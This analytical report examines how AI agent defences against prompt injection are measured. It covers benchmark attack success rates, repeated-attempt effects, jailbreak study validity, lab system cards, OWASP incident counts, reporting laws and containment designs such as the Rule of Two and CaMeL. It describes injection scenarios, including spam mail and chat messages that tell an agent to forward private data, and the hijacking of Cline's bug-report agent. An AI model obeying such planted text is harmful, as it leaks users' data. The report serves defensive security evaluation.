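RoboSafe had the best protection of the six guardrails Wang and colleagues tested, with harm in only 5.75% of episodes on average. But it also stopped 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 11.33% of ordinary household tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. AgentSpec, a fixed-rule guardrail, interfered with only 3.36% of safe instructions and let the robot complete 63.76% of its tasks, but harm still occurred in 35.55% of attack episodes.

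Wang and colleagues also weight five measures equally in a leaderboard (bypasses, harm, false alarms, completed tasks and speed). RoboSafe comes last. It refuses nine orders in ten, which few people would want in a robot, but the exact ranking depends on giving speed the same weight as harm, and a hospital might choose different weights than a hobbyist would.

MAS-Guard avoids weights by aiming for the lowest attack success rate that keeps task success on harmless work above a minimum. Kachuee and colleagues set that minimum at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent's task success, the range of true rates compatible with its test results. The drawback is that small tests have wide intervals, which lower the minimum. If the unguarded agent completes 80% of its tasks, the minimum is about 71% in a test of 100 tasks and about 77% in a test of 1,000. A guardrail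 that cuts task success from 80% to 72% would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one.

A defense can also raise more false alarms than another but disrupt less of the agent's work. In Kashyap and colleagues' comparison on GPT-5.1, a document filter called DataSentinel raised false alarms in 20.9% of harmless runs, but the agent completed every task. CaMeL, which restricts the agent's plans and tool calls, raised false alarms in 4.7%, but task success fell from 98.4% to 77.0%. Anyone choosing between them by false alarm rate alone would pick CaMeL, even though the agent failed more tasks with it. Counting alarms separately is still useful because someone may have to review each one.

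AgentShield had no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, which were AgentDojo's 97 tasks repeated five times on GPT-4o-mini. That is a good result for the decoys, because a harmless task has no reason to call a tool with an obviously criminal name. It is weaker evidence for the list of approved values, which someone has to fill in for each setting. In a benchmark with 97 known tasks, it's possible to include every legitimate account, but a real bank customer will eventually pay someone who isn't on the list.

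### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate usually describes one attempt, but an attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)^K**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Ten attackers who each make 100 attempts will produce ten successes on average, but only about six of the attackers will succeed at all. Someone estimating expected harm has to multiply the per-attempt rate by the number of attempts or the per-attacker rate by the number of attackers.

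Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose two agents each obey 1% of single attempts across 100 scenarios, so a single-attempt test gives them the same score. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the scenario. The second always fails in one scenario and never in the other 99. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker will have beaten the first agent in about 63 scenarios and the second in one.

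Real models are in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The formula is therefore roughly right for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for 100, so a lab has to measure the 100-attempt rate directly. The formula presumably fails at 100 because attacks succeed early in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

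Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in a jailbreak experiment. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's older Llama 2 model under 49 settings and drew 49 responses for each combination. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the model's wording more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many others that had almost no chance of success a small chance per response, which becomes a much larger chance over 49 responses.

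In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of 160 requests from an earlier evaluation 50 times, with no attack method. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier evaluation had scored 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The judges of success weren't identical, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a good part of the attack methods' apparent success seems to have come from repeated attempts.

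Attackers can also persist within one conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models with single messages and with multi-turn conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. A company that chooses a chatbot's model by the best single-message score may therefore choose the wrong one. Cisco sells AI security products, but a changed ranking isn't an especially self-serving finding.

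### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of the quantity it estimates.

Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 responses to each request for its own method and picked the most promising one, but drew only one response for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, where adding patients would not fix the comparison.

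Poorly chosen test items can make a measurement invalid. The earlier evaluation that supplied the 160 requests reported high success rates for requests about political activity as a sign that models were breaking their providers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. One clearly violated it, seven were borderline, and two were permitted, so a model could answer those two without breaking the rules.

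Injection tests have a version of this problem. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that many AgentDojo tasks leave sensitive details, such as a recipient, entirely to content that an attacker could have written. They built a benchmark with about 30 times as many user requests, in which users state more of these details themselves, and Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of attacks on it. Real users probably state the details in some requests and leave them to outside content in others. But Agent-Sentry checks where each detail came from, so requests that state the details are likely to be easier for it. Its score on AgentDojo and a similar public benchmark is therefore safer to quote.

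The other weak point is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judges are often language models themselves. If a judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, the expected score is:

**measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)**

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge flags 90% of successful attacks (t = 0.9) and 30% of failed ones (f = 0.3) on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

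Judging errors distort the measured success rate more when a defence is good. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 95% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes will be mistakes. A new version that halves the true rate will show a measured rate of about 2.5%, which looks like little progress. As models improve, errors that went unnoticed when half of attacks succeeded start to dominate the results. AgentDojo-style tests avoid most of this problem by checking for a file or a payment, which is an advantage of testing agents over testing chat.

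People still overlook that attack success rates can differ by chance. Rassul and Rashid tested spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text and tells the model to ignore instructions in it. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.3%, with 512 runs in each condition, and the paper counts this as a regression. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The result does show that spotlighting gave no visible help on that model.

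None of this applies to a tester who only wants to find a vulnerability. One successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, however many attempts were made. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from their criticism.

### What the labs publish

AI labs report injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The table gives figures for three of Anthropic's 2026 models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

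| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
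| Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the setting, a larger difference than most model upgrades could make. The claim "Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies where the model was working and how many attempts the attacker had. At 200 attempts, the safeguards in the graphical interface cut successful attacks by about a quarter, which is useful but wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

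The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable because the benchmark and the number of attempts are the same. Opus 5's 2.0% and Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts would show that injections had become 17 times less effective only if Gray Swan used the same scenarios and attacks for both. The 0% in the browser is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low failure rate.

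A shared benchmark's grading can change over time. *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the company's work for Anthropic, describes the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the company maintains with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. While evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected errors in the benchmark's grading. The published numbers use the new grading, so comparing them with an older system card requires checking which grading that card used.

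Comparing labs is harder still. VentureBeat compared their documents around the end of May 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, connectors to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. Meta had no card for a closed model, and its listed test was AgentDojo.

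A customer couldn't have ranked the four companies from these documents. The differences also benefit labs that disclose less, because 78.6% makes an alarming headline and a lab that publishes no figure for 200 attempts avoids one.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported direct and indirect attacks separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks sent directly in chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. The result for indirect attacks is the relevant one for someone running an agent on incoming email.

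Both companies have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 card, concludes that resistance to indirect injection improved again. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also covers prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Hours instead of attempts

Counting attempts gives them all equal weight, but a script can make 200 overnight for very little money, while a specialist may spend a week on one. Gray Swan's Shade tool falls between the two, since it adapts its attacks automatically and gets up to 200 attempts in coding tests.

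The UK AI Security Institute has used another measure, the hours of expert work needed to find a successful attack. It can show improvement even when the attack success rate no longer does. Suppose a team of specialists eventually breaks both the old and the new version of a system, the old one after two hours and the new one after 40. The success rate is 100% for both, but the new version takes 20 times as long to break. Hours, unlike a percentage, also let a defender compare the wages for 40 hours of a specialist's work with what an attacker would gain.

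Measuring how many hours experts need to break a system has its own difficulties. Experts are scarce, so a result may rest on three or four people, one of whom may have broken a similar system the month before. If a team gives up after 40 hours without success, its result should be recorded as "more than 40". Leaving that team out of the average would make the system look easier to break than it is. Experts' tools also improve, and an expert with a strong AI assistant gets more done in an hour, so a fall in hours between two years doesn't necessarily mean that the defence got weaker.

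Hours to the first success also measure how much work it takes to discover an attack, not how much it takes to use it on each victim. An attack that took one specialist 40 hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy.

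## The case for counting incidents and losses

An attack test doesn't show how many attacks a company will face in a year or what the successful ones will cost. Even if a client's filter blocks 94% of violations, its insurer may still have to pay a $2 million claim. Security economists, insurers and some policy researchers therefore argue that companies buy protection to reduce their losses, so the way to judge it is to check whether those losses fall.

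The argument doesn't depend on harm being easy to measure, and its more careful advocates explain at length why it isn't.

### The Atlantic Council's framework

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes this case in full for conventional cybersecurity. Its report *Counting the costs* argues that US policymakers do not know how much harm insecure computers cause or which policies reduce it. In 2024 federal auditors criticised the national cybersecurity strategy for having no outcome measures. The White House cyber office replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". The Council thinks the office was right, and compares it to a central bank without figures for inflation or unemployment.

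The framework divides measures into inputs, attributes and outcomes. Inputs are outside pressures, mainly market incentives and policy. Attributes describe the system, such as how many vulnerabilities people have found or how many firms have adopted a practice. Outcomes are the resulting benefits and harms. The harms include financial losses, injuries, downtime and compromised information. Block rates and attack success rates are attributes in this framework.

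The Council applies a stricter standard than usual and objects to the auditors' proposal to count incident reports, because a count doesn't measure damage. Ten incidents that cost $1,000 each and ten that cost $10 million each give the same total.

The Council distrusts attributes partly because people change their behavior in response to security measures. NIST used to recommend complicated passwords and frequent changes, reasonably expecting that these would make passwords harder to guess. Users responded by rotating between similar passwords and adding endings such as "123!", and attackers built dictionaries of these habits. Measured compliance would have risen steadily while accounts became easier to break into. Approval prompts for AI agents may have the same problem, if users really do accept 93% of them.

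Figures on incidents and losses don't rely on a theory about which practices work. They also include damage done by the protection itself, which a count of prevented threats would leave out. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world and grounded flights, and the Atlantic Council cites an insurance firm's estimate that it cost $5.4 billion.

Adding up the harm is difficult. For 2022, the International Monetary Fund put reported cyber losses at around $5 billion, the FBI put losses in the United States alone at $10.3 billion, and a White House official quoted $8.4 trillion worldwide. The largest figure is about 1,680 times the smallest, and the FBI's figure for one country is about double the IMF's. The sources use different methods and disagree about what counts as a cyber incident. With errors this large, a policy could halve losses and the change could easily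 go unnoticed.

Companies also rarely publish what incidents cost them. By March 2025, listed companies had filed nearly 200 cyber incident reports with the US financial regulator, and seven of those reports included a cost estimate. Some victims don't know they have lost anything, because a thief who copies data leaves the original in place. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, and had access to some systems for about nine months before anyone noticed.

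Even a correct total doesn't show whether a defense worked unless it is compared with what would have happened without the defense. After the US government stepped up its operations against ransomware gangs, Microsoft's figures appeared to show ransomware attacks nearly tripling. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have quadrupled without them. OWASP had the same difficulty interpreting a low count for prompt injection.

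### What OWASP counted

OWASP based its earlier lists for language-model applications on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the software-security firm ReversingLabs. The project built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the ranking.

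The vote still counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders thought a single noisy year of data shouldn't override hundreds of practitioners. Where the vote and the incidents disagree widely, the incidents can still move an entry by a tier. The table draws on Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the document at length.

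| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agree |
| Excessive agency (an agent with more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs) | 6 | 3 | Agree |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

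Misinformation showed the widest gap. OWASP's category covers wrong answers that a person or a program acts on, even when there is no attacker. In Invicti's example, an AI assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Someone who relied only on the incident record would spend less on injection filters and more on checking model output.

It isn't obvious how prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second on both lists, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have averaged scores instead, with prompt injection far enough ahead in the vote to stay first despite its low rank in the data. That would fit the project leaders' statement, relayed by ReversingLabs, that the balance between the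 two weights determined every final rank. But Invicti says the entry kept its place mainly because of the defence effect, OWASP's explanation for the low count, which would mean that OWASP gave this explanation more weight than the count itself.

The word "incident" is also a problem. In OWASP's announcement, Wilson refers to "thousands of real-world incidents", but vulnerability databases list software flaws, which can get an entry before anyone has exploited them. Adnan Khan reported the hole in Cline's bug-report agent in January, when it had no known victim, and the incident came in February. A ranking based on records of both vulnerabilities and incidents partly measures where researchers have been looking.

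The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort might matter too. Prompt injection ranked outside the top ten, so if each sorted record went into one category, it accounts for at most 603 of the 6,639 sorted records, which is fewer than the number left unsorted. Records of injections may well lack detail, because showing that a model followed planted instructions usually requires the full log of its input.

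### Five explanations for a low count

An attack has to get through several steps before it appears in a public database as a prompt injection:

**records = attacks × share that succeed × share noticed × share reported publicly × share filed as injection**

OWASP's defence effect is a claim about the second factor, but a low value for any other factor would reduce the count just as well. In the invented figures below, every row ends with 100 records.

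| Explanation | Attacks | Successful | Noticed | Reported | Filed as injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Few attacks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Undetected attacks | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Unreported attacks | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Records filed by effect | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 100 |

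In the last three rows, attackers succeed 20 times as often as in the first two. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection would want to know which row applies to them.

Some evidence suggests that defences against injection are strong. The assistant in the LLMail-Inject challenge took no action on most of the attack emails that reached it, and attack success rates against recent models have fallen on shared benchmarks. But companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, and the vote and the incident record agree about those. To explain the low injection counts, defences would have to keep injections out of the incident record without doing the same for leaks. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with Invicti's conclusion that low counts "mean the defenses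 are working".

There may also be few attacks, because criminals who can still get in with a stolen password may not bother to learn about agents. Some attacks may go undetected, because a hijacked agent uses its own valid credentials and the log shows an authorised program doing something it is allowed to do. Others may go unreported, because a company that finds an injection and repairs the damage usually has no duty to disclose it and has an obvious reason to keep it quiet.

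Filing by effect has the most direct evidence. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a chart in the new edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry vectors on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts in the centre. The four amplifiers include excessive agency. The other six risks divide naturally into three entry vectors (prompt injection, supply chain and data poisoning) and three impacts (information disclosure, runaway consumption and misinformation).

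One attack can fall into several categories. At Cline, the attacker got in through a prompt injection in a title, the agent's shell access made the attack serious, and the result was a tampered software package. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably pick supply chain, and the injection would not be counted.

The changes in rank are consistent with the new data recording results more often than causes. Between 2025 and 2026, none of the three causes rose, and supply chain and poisoning each fell one place. Two of the three results rose and none fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because the vote still determines most of the ranking and OWASP also redefined runaway consumption for the new edition.

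### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check would be to re-read the incident records, which OWASP already has. A few people could take a random sample of several hundred and note the entry point, the amplifier and the result separately. If many of the disclosure and excessive-agency records began with planted text, prompt injection would move up the incident ranking even though the incidents themselves hadn't changed. The reviewers would also learn how often a record has too little detail to identify a cause.

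To tell whether low incident counts reflect strong defences or few attacks, researchers could set up unprotected decoy agents that read public web pages and incoming email but have nothing real to steal. If nobody attacked them for months, attacks of that kind would seem rare. If attackers hijacked them every week while similar protected agents stayed safe, OWASP's explanation would seem much more plausible. The decoys would have to resemble agents that attackers want, since an empty mailbox might attract nobody.

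Undetected attacks should turn up in old logs. Investigators could search stored sessions from companies that have never recorded a prompt injection, looking for planted instructions followed by actions the user hadn't requested. This works only if the company kept both the text the agent read and a list of its tool calls.

Estimating the number of unreported attacks requires a second, confidential list, perhaps from firms that investigate breaches. Suppose the confidential list has 60 cases, the public list has 40, and 12 appear on both. The public list then contains a fifth of the confidential cases. If it also contains a fifth of all cases, the total is about 200. But large incidents are more likely to reach both lists, so the true total would probably be higher.

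These explanations could all be true, and some misfiling seems almost certain when one attack fits three categories. The published evidence doesn't establish that defences account for most of the gap.

### Claims that no count can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley described the wider problem that no observation can show a system is secure, although a break-in can show that it is insecure. So when an expert says that a system can't be secure without a certain measure, nobody can prove the expert wrong, because a company that ignores the advice and suffers no breach may just have been lucky so far.

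Herley worried mainly that this lets mistakes accumulate in security advice. A new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a measure, but no experience counts as a reason to drop one. Defenders also have no agreed way to decide which measures matter most, while users and companies bear the burden of all of them.

OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk is open to this criticism. A high incident count would have confirmed the ranking, but OWASP took the low count as a sign of how hard teams work to prevent such attacks. The opposite claim can be just as hard to disprove, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can blame each new incident on a careless victim.

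The defence effect can be tested, though. Measles is rare in well-vaccinated countries, and the outbreaks that occur where vaccination rates fall are evidence that vaccines are the reason. Similarly, if OWASP's explanation is right, injections should be much more common where defences are weak. The project could also state before its next edition what result would persuade it to move prompt injection down the list.

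Herley's argument supports counting harm. The claim that agents without an input filter suffer more incidents per million documents read can be refuted if somebody counts both the incidents and the documents, whereas the claim that an agent without an input filter isn't secure can't be refuted.

### What makes a count usable

Comparing incident counts across years requires consistent definitions. OWASP changed several of its definitions for 2026. Prompt injection now explicitly covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as those that persist in an agent's memory. System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. These changes make sense because systems have changed, but anyone comparing counts from 2025 and 2027 would have to classify at least a sample of records under both sets of definitions to find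 out how much of any increase came from the new definitions.

Voluntary reporting causes a similar problem. If companies publish 10% of their injections one year and 30% the next, the count triples even if the number of attacks stays the same. Publicity, a new law or a popular database can all raise the share that companies report. Mandatory reporting should make that share higher and steadier, though still below 100%, because victims won't notice every attack and some will break the law.

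The third requirement is a measure of exposure. The Atlantic Council notes that public-safety officials look at violent crime per person, because a growing population will have more crime even if everyone is equally safe. It cites a 2015 study by Eric Jardine that adjusted cybercrime figures for the growth of the internet and found that most of them had improved or at least not worsened, although the raw totals had suggested that cybercrime was getting worse.

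The choice of denominator can determine whether an incident rate rises or falls. Suppose a company's agents have 40 incidents one year and 80 the next, while the number of agents grows from 1,000 to 1,500 and the number of outside documents they read grows from one million to four million. Incidents per agent rise by a third, from 0.040 to 0.053, but incidents per million documents fall by half, from 40 to 20.

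For indirect prompt injection, the number of documents read seems the better denominator, since each document gives an attacker an opportunity. For financial losses, the amount of money the agents can move might be better. The Council also expects different harms to need different denominators, such as the number of people for fraud against individuals and the size of the economy for ransomware payments.

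Vulnerability databases don't record how much anyone used the software, so OWASP's data can't provide a rate. Gateway operators do have usage figures, which could supply the denominator that incident records lack.

### Public databases and legal duties

Two public collections cover AI incidents in general. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone and build most entries from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news articles about AI incidents and hazards. Both are useful for finding cases, and they are broad enough to include harms no regulator thought to list. But their counts depend heavily on what journalists find interesting. The first leak of a customer list by an AI agent will get plenty of coverage, but later ones may get none once such leaks are common.

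Laws that require incident reporting define what counts as an incident and who must report it. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers of the models that need the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, whether or not they use AI. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, which began to apply on September 11, 2026.

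| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2026 in the Act as first passed |
| SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm involving a frontier model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
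| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | September 2026 |

Article 73 won't produce a usable series of incident reports soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. Even if reporting began on the original date, the series would be very short. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

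None of these reporting duties would have covered Cline's incident when it happened. Article 73 wouldn't apply because the AI Act doesn't treat sorting bug reports as a high-risk use. SB 53 wouldn't apply because Cline hadn't trained the model and nobody was hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began seven months after the incident, and Constantin notes that it governs products rather than how a company deploys an agent. Under today's rules, Cline might have had to report the tampered release, but the original mistake was giving an internal agent a shell and access to shared files.

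The thresholds make sense for regulators, who couldn't investigate every agent that sends an email to the wrong person. But they mean that the legal counts will consist mostly of rare, severe events and leave out many of the losses that runtime protection is supposed to prevent. The reports will also go to different authorities, so an attack on users in several countries could be counted several times or not at all.

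Short reporting deadlines are another difficulty, because a company rarely knows its losses within 72 hours. The Atlantic Council therefore wants existing US reporting rules to require a consistent estimate of the impact, which companies would update as they learn more. It also wants one federal body to collect and publish the results. With both changes, officials could compare the cost of incidents from year to year instead of only the number of reports.

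Insurance comes closer to meeting the requirements than any of the public sources. The policy defines a covered loss, the client has to report it to get paid, and the insurer knows how many companies it covered and for how long. But insurers know mainly about their own customers, and the Council warns that claims may not include the full cost. Small losses also tend to be missing from claims data. If a client had a $50,000 deductible and its agent caused a $50,000 loss every year, its record would show no claims.

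## The case for measuring what a fooled model can do

A company that judges its protection by its losses finds out that an agent had too much access only after somebody has exploited it. It could have found out earlier by listing what the agent can read, change and send. People who favour containment consider this access the most useful thing to measure.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the model to a program running under an operating system. The operating system can stop a program from reading another user's files without knowing whether the program is trustworthy, because the check runs outside the program.

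Measuring what a fooled model can do has a big advantage over attack tests, because an attack success rate covers only the attacks in the test, and later attackers may have better ones. An agent with no way to send data out can't leak the customer list, however cleverly someone phrases the request. Such limits also help when there is no attacker, since an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them by mistake.

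### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A person or some other reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three.

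In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message that contains an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The theft requires all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or wait for a person to check its drafts. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web at first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

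Applying the rule requires knowing everything the agent can reach, and indirect access is easy to miss. A reviewer who checked only the permissions that Cline's bug-report agent had on the project might have approved it without noticing the shared file store that led to the publishing credentials.

### Four candidate measures

Each agent either follows the rule or breaks it, so a company with hundreds of agents could report the share that break it, along with three other numbers. None of these has a standard definition, and the formulas below are only one way to calculate them.

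| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised risky agents | Agents with untrusted input, private data and outward action but no approval step ÷ all agents | Routes through other agents or shared files |
| Permission use | Permissions used in the past 90 days ÷ permissions granted | How dangerous each permission is |
| Approval coverage | Consequential actions that wait for approval ÷ all consequential actions | Whether reviewers notice the bad ones |
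| Largest loss per session | The most harm that the agent's permissions and limits allow in one session | How likely the loss is; repeated sessions |

Suppose an invoice agent holds 40 permissions and has used 10 of them (25%) in the past 90 days. The company could probably remove most of the other 30 without trouble, but one of them might be the permission to restore a backup, which nobody needs in a normal quarter.

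If the agent can make payments of up to $500 and nothing limits their number, the loss from a session with 40 payments can reach $20,000. A cap of $1,000 per session would reduce that by 95%. But if the planted text is in a document that the agent reads every morning, the loss could still reach $20,000 after 20 sessions. The possible loss is also much harder to calculate for data than for payments, because it depends on who gets a stolen customer list and what they do with it.

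### OWASP's scoring system and maturity framework

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for vulnerabilities in agents, starts from a flaw's score on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. It then adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse. Version 0.8 uses this formula:

**score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M**

B is the CVSS score, and F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw and is 0.97 by default. M is 1 for weak mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

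Two of the ten factors are whether the agent can commit actions without human approval and how broad and privileged its tools are. These are rough versions of approval coverage and permissions granted. None of the factors compares permissions granted with permissions used, or quantifies how much could be lost in a session.

The two relevant factors also have little influence on the result. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on. The CVSS score is 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5, and the final score is 8.9. If the company took away the agent's tools and made a person approve every action, the factors would add up to 6.0 and the final score would fall to 8.2, still in the same severity band. In practice the CVSS score might fall as well, because the agent could do less damage.

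Even strong mitigations lower an AIVSS score by at most a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional. OWASP also warns against averaging the scores or treating a score that is a third lower as a third less risk, because the scores only rank findings. AIVSS can therefore help a company decide what to fix first, but the company can't use it to calculate expected losses. OWASP's written advice emphasizes containment more than the formula does. When most of a high score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone won't help much.

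Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the maturity framework that OWASP released in June. The framework is a grid with six kinds of deployment on one axis, from AI tools that employees adopt without permission to agents that a company builds itself, and four levels of governance on the other. The upper two levels include human approval of high-impact decisions or continuous oversight. Under the framework, a company whose governance lags behind its agents should either invest in better controls or cut the agents' permissions and autonomy. This is also containment advice, but a company can place itself on the grid without calculating any of the four measures.

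### How CaMeL protects the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that builds containment into the agent. CaMeL uses one language model as a planner, which receives the user's request and the tool descriptions but never the untrusted content. A second, quarantined model processes that content and has no tools.

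*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the messages, gets the address from the quarantined model and sends Bob the time. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

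Suppose someone posts a message in the channel telling the agent to email the whole conversation to an outsider. The planner finished the program before the interpreter fetched that message, so the program has no such step, and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. This holds even if the injection completely fools the quarantined model.

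The attacker can still change the values that the plan uses. If a message in the channel gives a false address for Bob, the meeting time goes to the wrong person unless a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an example policy that blocks a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. This would block payment of a forged invoice, but also of many real ones, because a genuine supplier's account number often comes from the invoice too. The company could exempt known suppliers, but someone would have to keep the list of suppliers up to date.

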